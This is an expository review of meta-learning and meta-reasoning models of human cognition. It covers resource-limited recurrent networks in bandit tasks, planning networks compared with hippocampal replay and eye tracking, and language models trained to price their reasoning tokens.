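The network is also consistent with evidence that people adjust their strategy to the situation before they get any feedback, as John Payne's participants did. This is a problem for theories in which people learn what works as they go, but a meta-learned model has already done that learning on other tasks. Binz and colleagues add that no Bayesian model has yet captured all the findings from this study and from the work on base rates, though they accept that one could in principle.

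### Exploring with fewer bits

Binz and Schulz applied the same kind of limit to RL², the method that trains a recurrent network to learn through its activity. Training searches for

$$\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big[q(W\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(W)\big]\le C.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on play $t$, $H$ is the number of plays, $W$ are the network's weights, and $p(W)$ is their prior. Training adjusts $\Lambda$, which sets the distribution $q$ of the weights. The limit on description length is $C$, and Binz and Schulz tried values from 1 to 10,000 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so even the largest of these learning procedures would fit in less than two kilobytes.

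They compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 problems with two slot machines and ten plays per problem. To describe how a person or a network explored, they fitted the formula

$$P(\text{choose machine 1})=\Phi\Big(w_1V+w_2R+w_3\frac{V}{S}\Big),$$

where $V$ is the difference between the machines' estimated payouts, $R$ is the difference in uncertainty, $S$ is their combined uncertainty, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the total into a probability.

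Each term corresponds to a way of exploring. With only $w_1$, the player favours the machine that looks better but sometimes picks the other at random, regardless of how much is known about either. A positive $w_2$ adds a bonus for the more uncertain machine, as UCB1 does. The last term describes **Thompson sampling**, in which the player draws one plausible payout for each machine from current beliefs and plays the machine with the higher draw. If one machine looks 2 points better and the standard deviations of the two estimates are 1 and 3 points, Thompson sampling picks the better-looking machine 74 percent of the time. Once both standard deviations have fallen to 0.5, it picks that machine more than 99 percent of the time.

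| Description length | How the networks explored |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | By estimated payouts alone, with a lot of randomness |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | Increasingly by Thompson sampling, with a small influence of estimated payouts alone |
| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | Mainly by Thompson sampling, with a small bonus for uncertainty |

In the networks with the shortest descriptions, $w_1$ averaged about 0.15. A player using only that weight picks a machine that looks 2 points better only 62 percent of the time. Networks with longer descriptions have room to track uncertainty and use it.

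The limited networks fitted people's choices better than the standard rules or the three-term formula did. They were the best model for 32 of the 44 people. On the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, they scored 5,563, compared with 6,159 for the formula.

Experimenters cannot ask people to use a shorter algorithm, so Binz and Schulz turned to two earlier experiments on people whose resources probably differed. One used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose 100 times among four options. Two options always pay 100 points but carry occasional penalties that average 125 per choice, for an average net loss of 25. The other two pay 50, with penalties that average 25, for an average net gain of 25. Healthy people learn to prefer the second pair, but in 1994 Antoine Bechara and coworkers found that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal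 cortex kept preferring the first.

Limited description length can explain a preference for the worse options, but random choice alone can't, since it would split the choices equally. A learner soon knows the steady payment but has to average over many choices to estimate an irregular penalty. If the penalty came one time in ten, 35 percent of learners would see none in their first ten tries. Networks with long descriptions mostly chose the better options, while those with short enough descriptions mostly chose the options that paid more each time but lost money overall, as the patients did.

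The other experiment, by Leah Somerville and coworkers, studied exploration through adolescence in 147 people aged 12 to 28. Each person completed 160 problems with two machines. In each problem, the experimenters chose the first four plays, and the participant then had either one or six free plays. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six plays left than with one. Older participants adjusted this choice to the number of remaining plays more than younger ones did. Participants also picked the worse-looking machine more often when they had more plays left, but this effect did not change with age.

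Networks with longer descriptions behaved like older participants on both measures, but their deliberate exploration increased only about half as much as people's. Binz and Schulz retrained the networks with 50 percent more noise in the payouts, in case people expected noisier machines. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

In the retraining, changing the training tasks had some of the same effect as changing description length, so description length is hard to separate from experience. Commenting on the 2024 review, Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley make the general point that people may learn differently at different ages because their capacity has grown or because they have adapted to different surroundings. Researchers can vary capacity and surroundings separately in meta-learned models, but the adolescent data don't show how much each contributes.

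### How much freedom do the modellers have?

The review by Binz and colleagues appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with more than 20 commentaries. In *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*, Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) objected that its approach leads to "black box" models with up to billions of free parameters. In their view, researchers can't interpret such models in psychological terms or test them properly.

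They prefer to copy known brain circuits and let learning adjust only a few settings. In their model, a module that represents the medial prefrontal cortex tracks the rate of reward. When the rate falls, this module triggers the release of dopamine and norepinephrine, which make other modules, such as those for memory or attention, more effective. Each boost carries a penalty, and the model learns the settings that maximize reward minus this penalty. It can therefore adjust its effort to suit the situation. The model also predicts brain activity and the release of each chemical, which experiments can check.

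Binz and colleagues replied that a network's weights are not free parameters in the usual sense, because training sets them to perform a task well and uses no human data. Researchers can compare each trained model with its rivals, and reject it, using brain recordings as well as behaviour. Binz and colleagues accept that the framework as a whole is harder to refute, but they think its purpose is to generate useful theories.

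They are right about the weights, because a network trained only to earn payouts can't use its many weights to imitate 44 particular people. But researchers still choose the training tasks, the kind of limit and the design of the network, and they can change these after seeing the human results. Binz and Schulz had to invent a family of tasks for the Iowa comparison because the patients had faced only one task. They also added the extra noise in the adolescent comparison after their first attempt fell short. Both choices were reasonable, but a measure that counts only fitted parameters would not penalise them.

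Erin Grant, who had helped prove that MAML is a form of hierarchical Bayesian inference, made a related objection. Grant argued that too little besides data constrains these models, which makes it hard to judge what they imply about people. Grant wants modellers to use evidence from neuroscience and from realistic environments as well. A proof like the one for MAML also helps, because it identifies the prior and the estimation method that the network uses, but a network that learns through its activity has no such guarantee. In a later study of how a learner might acquire syllable structure, Grant and coworkers relaxed the algorithm to suit the problem and so gave up its exact link to Bayesian inference.

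Binz and colleagues welcomed this proposal and suggested testing whether networks that learn by gradient descent or networks that learn through their activity better match human behaviour. They had already said that poor interpretability was perhaps the greatest weakness of meta-learning. One remedy is to design a network whose output people can read. For instance, the network in the study of shortcuts produced a weight for each clue, so the researchers could see which strategy it was using. Another remedy is to test a network in psychological experiments as if it were a participant.

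Two other groups of commentators defended the older approach. To build a Bayesian model, a researcher has to write down the problem that people are supposedly solving, and the commentators think this is valuable in itself. Binz and colleagues answered that a meta-learning researcher can do the same by defining a task family, training a network on samples from it, and comparing the result with networks trained under other assumptions. This is true when the researcher writes down the family, but when the tasks come from a large collection of real cases, the assumptions are in the data and harder to inspect.

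### Does meta-learning need metacognition?

Chris Fields and James Glazebrook regard meta-learning as one function of metacognition, and in their commentary they ask where its training signal comes from. When a psychologist trains a network, the psychologist measures its errors and the outer loop uses them. A person or an animal has no one to do this, so whatever part of it improves its learning has to get the signal from the parts that interact directly with the world. Those parts can't have acquired this role through meta-learning, because they would then need trainers of their own, and so on without end. Fields and Glazebrook conclude that some parts must be fairly inflexible, so the whole system will always fall somewhat short of the optimum.

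Binz and colleagues do not address this regress in their response, but they stress that they use meta-learning as a tool for building models and make no claim about how people acquire their ways of learning. That is a fair defence of the three limited networks, which represent a person whose learning procedure is already in place. It also means that a good match with human behaviour doesn't show that people came to behave that way through anything like the network's training.

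A theory of how people learn to learn can avoid an infinite regress because the process can stop at a level that works well enough, as it can in deciding how to decide. Evolution could have supplied fixed signals such as hunger and pain, which are imperfect guides but don't have to be learned.

### The same effort on every problem

Each of the three limited networks produces an answer in a single pass, and its number of units and connections fixes how much calculation that pass takes. A recurrent network makes one pass for each new observation, so a longer task takes more calculation in total. None of the networks monitors its own reasoning or decides when to stop, so none can do more calculation for a hard choice than for an easy one.

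People vary how long they think, as the Lichess players did when they spent longer on some moves than on others. A network that uses a fixed amount of effort for every move might reproduce the players' choices, but it can't explain why their thinking time varied.

Fixed effort also wastes computation. In the original simulation example, an agent that always runs three simulations improves its choice by 0.100. Subtracting 0.030 for the computation leaves a net gain of 0.070. The optimal agent, which stops early when the results are clear, has a net gain of 0.077. The limits on bits and units can't capture this difference because they restrict the learner in the same way on every problem.

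Moskovitz, Miller and coworkers proposed a more flexible model in 2022. It learns a simple default policy and a more complex one that can override it, with one penalty for the complexity of the default and another for departing from it. The second penalty applies only when the situation calls for something unusual, much as people rely on habit until it fails. To think for longer, and not just depart from a habit, a network has to be able to run extra steps before it acts and learn when they are worth the delay.

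## Networks that learn what to think about

A recurrent network trained by meta-reinforcement learning takes a series of actions and stores what it has learned in its changing activity. A designer can let it think before it acts by adding actions that run a computation, such as recalling a memory or simulating a move, without changing the world. The result becomes part of the network's next input, and each of these actions earns a small negative reward. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over many tasks, which produces a policy for choosing computations within each task.

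In the simulation example, such a network would have three actions: simulate the unknown option, take it, or take the sure 0.5. Each simulation would deduct 0.01 and return a success or a failure. If every success rate were equally common in training, the network would earn the most by tracking successes and failures and stopping where the optimal agent stops, after two to five simulations. If training drew the rates from the Beta(20,20) family, it would earn the most by never simulating. A single training process could therefore teach the network both the family and a metalevel policy suited to it. Bayesian metalevel policy search learns only the policy, so someone must supply the prior.

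### Two early versions

Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, built an agent that steers a spaceship among one to five planets. The ship can fire its thrusters only once and must be at a target 11 time steps later, while the planets' gravity bends its path. The agent's controller proposes a burst of thrust, and its manager either carries out the proposal or sends it to an "expert", a model that predicts where the ship would go. A memory passes the prediction back to the controller, which makes a new proposal. The manager learns by trial and error to minimise the size of the miss plus a penalty for each consultation.

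With five planets, an agent that fired immediately had an average loss of 0.583, on a scale where anything above 0.15 misses the target. Consulting a perfect simulator for a fixed number of rounds cut the loss to 0.068 at best, and a learned model of how the planets and ship interact cut it to 0.117. A cruder model that predicted only the ship's final position cut it to 0.375. A manager that chose its own number of rounds used more on hard scenes than on easy ones. Its total loss, counting computation, was typically 15 percent lower than that of the best fixed number of rounds when both used the perfect simulator, and 11 percent lower when both used the learned model.

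Choosing between experts was harder than choosing how long to consult one. When the manager could use either the crude model or the better one, it mostly used the better one, but only 9 percent of the trained versions beat the best agent with a fixed number of rounds. Hamrick and colleagues partly attribute this to a training term that rewarded randomness, which made the manager keep consulting experts when the penalty for doing so was too high.

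In the second early version, *Generalization in planning by metalearning to metareason* (2019), Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues trained a learner across a family of Mouselab problems so that it would not have to be trained from scratch for each new environment. The webs varied in size, the fee for a click, and how often a location held −1, 0 or 1. Within each problem, the learner estimated the value of a click from a weighted sum of features and revised the weights by Bayes' rule after every route. The outer loop chose the prior over those weights that gave the highest total reward over 20 routes in a new problem.

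The learned prior did far better than an uninformative one, but it did so from the first route, and practice on a new web added little. Callaway and colleagues suggest this is because they designed the features by hand, and the features mean much the same in every web. One good set of weights may have been enough for the whole family of webs. This would suit an agent that keeps changing environments, but it left the inner loop with almost nothing to learn.

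### Imagining a route

A recurrent network can learn its own features. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained one to navigate mazes and compared it with 94 people who played the same game online. Each round lasted 20 seconds. The maze was a 4-by-4 grid with random walls and a hidden goal, and a player who left by one edge re-entered at the opposite one. Once the player found the goal, the game moved them to a random square, and they earned more each time they returned to the goal.

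The researchers timed people in extra rounds that displayed the best route, to measure how long it took to see the maze and press keys. They estimated thinking time as the additional delay in ordinary rounds. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before their first move from a new square.

The network could make a move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, which took 120. To imagine a route, it drew up to eight moves from its current policy and predicted where each would lead. It then received the list of moves and a signal for whether they had reached the goal. The only penalty was lost time, so imagining a route was worthwhile if it shortened the real one by more than 0.3 moves on average. Over 8 million rounds, the network learned by itself when to imagine a route. Those rounds covered about 3 percent of the possible mazes, so nearly every maze in the tests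 was new to it.

The trained networks imagined routes in about 30 percent of their steps, and more often where people thought longer. When the researchers made the networks follow people's paths, the networks' probability of imagining a route had a correlation of 0.19 with human thinking time. Distance to the goal was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. With distance held constant, the networks' correlation fell to 0.07, which is well above chance but explains only about half a percent of the remaining variation between moves. The networks matched the broad pattern of when people think, but captured little of why one move took longer than another at the same distance.

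The evidence that imagined routes helped the networks is much stronger, because the researchers could manipulate the routes directly. When they forced a network to imagine more routes before setting off, it reached the goal in fewer moves, with gains up to at least 15 routes. Most of this benefit disappeared when the network didn't receive the results, so the extra processing steps alone don't explain it. Networks also earned less when the researchers blocked imagined routes or shuffled their timing. After imagining a route that reached the goal, a network was more likely to take that route's first move, and after imagining one that failed, it was less likely to.

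These routes give the network no new information. It already receives the position of the walls and remembers the goal, so in principle it could pick the best move immediately. Jensen and colleagues found two reasons why it doesn't. Smaller networks often imagined more routes than larger ones that performed equally well, which suggests that thinking compensates for limited capacity. Networks of every size also imagined more routes early in training, when they had seen less data, so thinking can make up for a lack of experience too. Jensen and colleagues believe this lack of experience is a major reason why animals plan, since learning an instant response to every situation would take too long. Their own network is a poor model of that advantage, because it needed millions of rounds to learn the task, whereas people played well after reading the instructions.

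They also compared imagined routes with **hippocampal replay**. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains cells that fire when an animal is in particular places. When a rat stands still, these cells sometimes fire in the order they would if it were running a route. Widloski and Foster had recorded this activity in three rats that alternated between a fixed "home" source of chocolate milk and one whose location changed.

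Replays before the trips home mostly avoided the walls and passed through the goal more often than through other places. The rat's next step matched the first step of the replay 62 percent of the time when the replay reached the goal, compared with 40 percent when it didn't. There was no clear difference before trips to the moving source, whose position the rat couldn't know. When a rat had several replays in a row before going home, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal, as in the network.

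This fits the idea that replay improves an animal's plan, but the researchers couldn't manipulate the rats' replays as they had the network's. A rat might have replayed the right route because it already meant to take it. The rats also had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward, so thinking took little time away from anything else, and the researchers found no link between waiting time and distance to the goal. The recordings therefore support the comparison between the contents of replays and imagined routes, but they don't test how rats decide when to think.

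### A network that chooses among computations

Jensen and colleagues' network decides when to imagine a route, but has no separate choice of which one. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, give their network a separate action for each computation, so that it can choose what to think about as well as how long. At each step, the network combines its new input $x_t$ with its previous activity $h_{t-1}$:

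$$h_t=f_\theta(x_t,h_{t-1}).$$

It uses $h_t$ to produce a probability for each available action and a prediction of future reward. Some actions are physical, such as taking a snack, and the others are mental. A mental action sends a request to an **information generator**, a separate module that stands for systems such as memory or a model of the world. The generator's answer becomes part of $x_{t+1}$, along with the last action and the last reward.

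Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where the rewards $r_t$ include both the payoff of the final choice and the penalties for computing. This is the objective of a metalevel decision process. In the standard version, a designer also specifies the belief state and how each result changes it. Here the network has to learn both, because nothing but its activity carries information from one step to the next. Training uses REINFORCE, the trial-and-error rule that also describes how some people learn to plan.

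Chen and colleagues trained separate networks for several tasks, with five copies for each:

| Task | What one computation returns | Penalty for each | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two or three snacks | A noisy estimate of one snack's value | 0.005, or 0.12 when switching snacks | People's eye movements |
| Choose one of two pictures (two versions) | A noisy estimate of one picture's value | 0.07 or 0.008, and 0.10 or 0.25 when switching | Recordings from monkeys' brains |
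| Plan a path through 11 locations | One location's reward and connections | 0.24 | People's eye movements |
| Accept or refuse an offer on a loop of nine objects | One object's features, and whether it earns points or ends the route | 0.02 | Magnetic recordings from people's brains |

The researchers interpret the network as the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and control, and the generator as other regions that it draws on, including the hippocampus. They did not train the networks on people's choices or brain recordings, but they did set the penalties for each task and adjust the randomness of the networks' actions to resemble that of the people and animals.

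### Choosing a snack

The known benchmark for the snack task comes from *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021). The paper analysed experiments in which people rated snacks from −10 to 10, then chose between two or three of them while a camera tracked their eyes. In its model, each moment of looking at a snack gives a noisy sample of its value. The decision-maker's belief about each snack has a mean and a precision, and each sample updates both by Bayes' rule, just as each specimen updated the biologist's estimate of an insect's length.

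With Chen and colleagues' settings, snack values have a mean of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of 4.33, and the noise has a standard deviation of 7. If the first three samples of a snack are all 8, they raise its estimated value by 2.2, then 1.2, then 0.8. Later samples count for less because the belief has become more precise.

Since a sample is useful only if it might change the choice, the best policy is to look at snacks whose value is still uncertain and at those in contention for first place. With three snacks, the one that looks worst is soon not worth looking at again, unless its value is much less certain than the others'. With two, the worse snack is also the runner-up, so it is still worth looking at. Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, reached a similar conclusion with a separate model,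 in which attention makes information more reliable and the decision-maker controls where to look. Their model, too, reproduced people's tendency to choose the item they have looked at longer.

Chen and colleagues' network learned both parts of the policy. Like people, it tended to look next at the snack it had looked at less, and with three snacks it looked at the worst one less and less as the trial went on. It reproduced most of the patterns in human looking that the optimal model explains, without being given Bayes' rule or a formula for the value of a sample.

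The researchers also looked for the optimal model's beliefs inside the network. Using simple linear formulas, they could recover the mean and precision for each snack almost perfectly from the network's activity, as well as which snack it was looking at. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mikulik and colleagues could sometimes recover such quantities just as well from an untrained network. The researchers here compared their results with shuffled labels, which would not show whether an untrained network does as well.

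The layout of the network's activity is more informative. The activity represented the estimate for each of two snacks along a separate direction, and which snack the network was attending to along a third. Looking at a snack moved the activity along that snack's direction, by smaller amounts as samples accumulated. The activity ended up in roughly the same place whichever snack the network looked at first. A system that updates Bayesian estimates should produce this pattern, but there is no reason to expect such a close match from one that simply stores its past inputs.

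### Monkeys choosing pictures

Two sets of recordings come from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes whose cells respond to the value of an option. In the first, by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, monkeys chose between pictures they had learned to associate with different rewards. The activity alternated between a pattern for the value of one picture and a pattern for the value of the other, as if the monkey were considering each in turn.

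The network's activity also alternated between the two pictures' values. In both the monkeys and the network, the chosen picture's value appeared more often than the other's. Switches were less common when the chosen picture had a higher value, and more common when the rejected picture did or before a mistake. However, the link between switching and the chosen picture's value was about three times as strong in the network as in the monkeys, and the link with the rejected picture's value was about half as strong.

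It is not surprising that the network alternates, because it can sample only one picture at a time and the researchers decoded the value of the picture it was sampling. The relation between switches and values is a better test, though the comparison with the monkeys still isn't exact. The recordings from the monkeys covered 800 milliseconds and continued after the monkeys had begun to fix on their choice, while the network's recordings stopped when it chose.

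In the second experiment, by Vincent McGinty and Shira Lupkin, the display prevented monkeys from judging a picture out of the corner of their eye, and they answered with a lever. The cells' activity reflected the value of the first picture the monkeys looked at, then the value of the second. As the second value appeared, the pattern for the first rotated to a new direction, and the second took roughly the direction the first had left. The network did the same, although Chen and colleagues had not built this in. For this test they made the network look at each picture for exactly two steps, so the result concerns how it stores what it finds and doesn't show how it chooses where to look.

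### Planning a path

For planning, the comparison comes from *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking* (Callaway, Yu and Mattar, 2024). On each trial, people saw 11 locations arranged in a circle, joined by arrows that formed a branching tree. Each location was worth between −8 and 8 points, and its value appeared only while the person looked at it. They had 15 seconds to look around and click their way to the end of a path. The 28 people in the analysis found the best path 63 percent of the time and earned 75 percent of the available points, hardly more than the 73 percent they would have earned by always taking the better next step. They gave later rewards only 57 percent as much weight as immediate ones, apparently because they often hadn't looked at the later ones. When they had seen the rewards, they weighted later and immediate ones almost equally.

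The network had one query for each location, plus an action that ended planning and let it move. A query returned the location's points, the two locations it led to and the one that led to it. Chen and colleagues made the network search forwards by barring it from querying a location until it had queried the one that led there.

People and networks both concentrated on locations near the start, often returning to them, and tended to extend paths that had gone well so far. A textbook search program doesn't need to return to a location, because it stores everything it has found. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the network's activity to weaken its memory, it became more likely to return to locations that had led to good outcomes.

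The preference for promising paths was weak in people. In their own analysis, Callaway and colleagues found that people were more likely to continue down a path if the last location they saw was worth more, but found no effect of earlier rewards on the path. Chen and colleagues looked only at unseen locations that came next on a path, and measured the total reward for the whole path. People may respond mostly to the latest reward and less to the running total.

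After looking at a location, people looked back at the one before it 12 percent of the time, which is more often than chance, but the network did not do this more often than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people were backtracking and that the network could avoid this more often. People also had to follow arrows across a circle, where neighbouring locations were no more likely to be connected than any others. The network received each location's connections directly, so it had less need to look back.

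When a query revealed a good reward, the network's preference for going to that location increased, as did its preference for the location leading to it. Bad rewards further along the path barely lowered its preference for the earlier location. The standard calculation sets a location's value to its own reward plus the value of the better location that follows. If a location has a reward of 1 and leads to two others worth −4 and −8, its value should be 1 − 4 = −3 once both are known. The network continued to treat it as if it were worth about 1. According to Chen and colleagues, this had surprisingly little effect on the network's behaviour. Eye movements can't show whether people make the same mistake.

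In the last task, planning couldn't be observed directly. Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess had taught people a loop of nine objects, such as a taxi, that differed in colour and category. Each offer specified a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the route. Each object along the route added 2 points if it had the first feature and subtracted 1 if it didn't, and people had to decide whether the total would be positive. Magnetic recordings of their brains suggested that some of them stepped through the loop in their heads. When they started one object earlier, the sequence of activity for the original starting object reappeared after a constant delay.

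The network stepped to the next object in the loop 97 percent of the time, and its activity showed the same delay. However, the set-up allowed little else. Chen and colleagues withheld the rules of each offer so that the network couldn't memorise the answers, and early in training they penalised it for querying objects off the route. A network that steps through objects in order and receives each one's identity is almost bound to show a shifted sequence of activity. The result shows that the model can represent mental simulation, but gives little reason to prefer it to another model that steps through the same objects.

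### Is learning to reason a kind of learning to learn?

Chen and colleagues conclude from these networks that, in general, thinking about a decision is a short course of learning. A person starts with a belief, revises it after each computation and continues until they choose. The data come from the person's own mind. Getting better at this process means getting better at learning, or in Chen and colleagues' words, "Learning how to reason is, in this sense, learning how to learn." The inner loop is thinking about one problem, and the outer loop is the experience that improves such thinking.

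They argue that both fields gain from this. Mental actions let meta-learned networks spend more effort on harder problems, which earlier ones couldn't do. Earlier meta-reasoning models chose computations but couldn't learn how the results should change the agent's beliefs. A single network that does both also avoids the infinite regress of deciding how to decide, because slow training shapes its choices rather than another round of deliberation.

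Critics could reply that this equates gathering information with thinking. Looking at a price tag tells a shopper something new, while adding up prices they have already seen only works out what follows from them. An ideal reasoner would benefit from looking at the tag but would not need to do the addition. The objection is especially strong here because several of the experiments use eye movements to measure thought, and people also move their eyes to gather information.

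Chen and colleagues have a good answer in the case of the snacks. People recognise a familiar snack far faster than they choose one, so they can't need most of their looking time to identify it. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people look and choose in similar ways when the snacks are no longer visible and only their places on the screen remain.

Monkeys do something similar. Ferro, Cash-Padgett and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*, showed two monkeys a gamble on one side of a screen and then another on the opposite side, blanking the screen after each. While the screen was blank, the monkeys often looked at where the gambles had been. When they did, cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of the gamble that had appeared there, even if the monkey had seen the other one since.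 The longer a monkey looked at an empty place, the more likely it was to choose that gamble, after accounting for each gamble's value. The effect was small, and a monkey might look towards a gamble because it already prefers it. But the screen was blank, so the monkey was not gathering new information about the gambles.

The answer is weaker for the path-planning task, where people couldn't know a location's points until they looked. Chen and colleagues accept that gathering information plays a large part there. They point out that people also showed signs of planning in where they looked, such as following promising paths, which would be hard to explain if they weren't combining what they saw. Another defence, from the original study, is that people usually plan and gather information together, as when they read a map or look at a chessboard. That makes the task realistic but doesn't separate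 the two activities.

A second look at a location comes closer to pure thought, because it reveals nothing new. If people used these looks to weigh the reward again, each further look at a bad reward should put them off more. Callaway and colleagues found no such effect. They suspect that people looked back to find their way around the tree, which would make the second look an aid to memory.

A further difficulty concerns the networks and doesn't depend on the eye-movement data. In every one of these tasks, the generator gives the network information that it doesn't have and couldn't work out, such as a snack's value or an object's colour. For the network, a request to the generator is therefore an observation. It counts as thinking only if the network and the generator together represent one mind that already contained the answer. Jensen and colleagues' maze is a purer case of thinking,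 because the network could have worked out everything in its imagined routes from information it already had.

Chen and colleagues' networks carry out the calculations involved in reasoning within their recurrent activity. When the planning network adjusts a location's value based on what follows it, it does not select that calculation or incur a separate penalty for it. A person adding up the rewards along a path in their head finds the adding slow and tiring and may decide not to do it, but the model has no action for making that decision.

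The equivalence therefore holds best for choosing what to consult and when to stop. An agent can use the same mathematics whether the next piece of information comes from memory or from a shop window, provided it is uncertain what it will find. I. J. Good let probabilities change through thought for the same reason. But an agent should not always trust the two sources equally. The network's snack samples are independent and centred on the true value, so enough of them would reveal it, whereas someone who recalls the same bad meal ten times has learned about only one meal. A network trained on independent samples would count that memory ten times, unless it had also learned in training that thoughts can repeat.

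### A fixed menu of thoughts

Chen and colleagues chose the possible computations for each task and fixed what each would return. The network learned which to use and in what order. The planning network could combine its 11 queries into a very large number of sequences, but it could not add a new kind of query. A chess player trained this way might learn which of the opponent's replies to examine first, but could not start asking which of their own pieces is badly placed unless a designer had included that question.

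Prat and Lamm objected that in meta-learning somebody has already decided what to learn, and the same objection applies here to thinking. Jensen and colleagues' network is slightly freer, because it learns the model of the maze that its imagined routes rely on. But its designers decided that a thought would be a route of up to eight moves. The network learned to act well, but training gave it no direct signal to make its imagined routes informative, and they consisted of the moves it was already likely to choose.

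The menu also limits what the networks show about learning to learn. Chen and colleagues trained each network from scratch on 10 to 15 million rounds of one kind of task, and within that task it could handle new snacks or new trees straight away. They expect sequences of mental actions to generalise well because the same steps can combine in many ways. But a network trained on snacks has no queries for planning a path, so these experiments couldn't test whether skill at one kind of thinking helps with another.

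One proposal is to train the information generator together with the network, so that the computations adapt to the task. An example is planning at different levels of detail. Someone organising a long journey might first compare countries and only later compare trains, because considering every train from the start would waste a lot of thought. A network with a fixed list of questions can plan this way only if its designer included both kinds.

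## Language models that learn how long to reason

A language model can write down any question, try to answer it, and use the answer in what it writes next, so nobody has to list the possible computations in advance. Because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, written reasoning does for a language model roughly what mental actions do for a recurrent network. The model still has to stop reasoning at some point and answer.

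### Learning from a prompt

If a prompt lists "banana 3", "tree 2" and "sky 0" and ends with the word "window", a large language model will usually continue with 2, the number of vowels, although nobody has told it the rule and its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this **in-context learning**. It became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, which sometimes needed only a few examples in its prompt to do nearly as well as models given extra training on the task.

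*When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the GPT-3 work with the view that in-context learning is an implicit form of meta-learning. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights on a huge range of text. In the inner loop, the model learns a task as it reads a prompt, using only the network's activity. RL² and the network that predicted insect lengths work the same way, except that their designers defined the task family. A language model's tasks are whatever patterns its training text contains, such as glossaries, score tables and worked exercises.

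Researchers disagree about what the inner loop computes, and *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two main theories. In one, the network imitates steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. In the other, it infers which task the examples come from, as a Bayesian would, or averages over the hypotheses that fit them. Grant and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, a few steps of gradient descent can give a Bayesian estimate, so it may be hard to tell the theories apart with experiments on regression problems.

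A system that has learned to learn should beat the best possible learner that has only the examples in the prompt. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) uses that learner as its lower standard, and a learner that already knows what the tasks have in common as its higher one. It reports that transformers come close to the higher standard on linear classification, a simple kind of problem. Nobody can calculate either standard for a commercial language model, because no formula describes its family of tasks. The evidence that in-context learning is meta-learning is therefore strong for small transformers on known problems, but more of an extrapolation for the models people use.

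### A price for every token

A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so if it answers immediately, it does about as much work on an easy sum as on a hard one. In-context learning alone doesn't change this. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a **chain of thought**, gives the model more calculation and somewhere to keep partial results. Reasoning models write long chains because training rewarded them for correct final answers and gave them little reason to be brief.

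In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues add a reason. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$, the reward for a chain $z$ is

$$R(z)=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid z,x)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing the chain, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability without it, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token, set to 0.1. Like the value of a computation, the reward is a benefit minus a penalty.

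Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent if it has to answer at once, and it then writes four chains:

| Tokens in the chain | Probability of the correct answer afterwards | Gain in log-probability | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.41 | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 50% | 3.22 | 1.0 | 2.22 |
| 25 | 90% | 3.81 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| 60 | 95% | 3.86 | 6.0 | −2.14 |

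Training keeps the chains whose reward is above the four-chain average of 0.32, which are those of 10 and 25 tokens, and adjusts the weights to make similar chains more likely. The 60-token chain gives the most certain answer, but compared with the 25-token chain it adds only 0.05 to the gain and 3.5 to the penalty for length. If the model had started at 95 percent, no chain could have gained more than 0.05, which is half the penalty for one token.

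Because the reward is logarithmic, raising the probability of the correct answer from 1 to 2 percent increases the reward as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent, though the second change prevents fifty times as many wrong answers.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small models from Meta on 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the results with those of STaR, an earlier method that keeps reasoning chains that lead to the correct answer, whatever their length. They counted a question as easy if the model could answer it correctly without reasoning.

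| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4% | 195 | 128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, token price | 50.1% | 145 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9% | 202 | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, token price | 63.5% | 139 | 89 |

The smaller model learned to adapt its reasoning to the difficulty of the question, shortening it by 44 percent on easy questions and 26 percent on hard ones. The larger model shortened its reasoning by 31 percent on both, so it learned to write less but was no better than STaR at reserving longer reasoning for hard questions. On exam questions from subjects outside the training set, both models again wrote about a third less than with STaR. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.5 percent and the larger one's fell from 40.2 to 36.4 percent, though both changes are within the margin of error.

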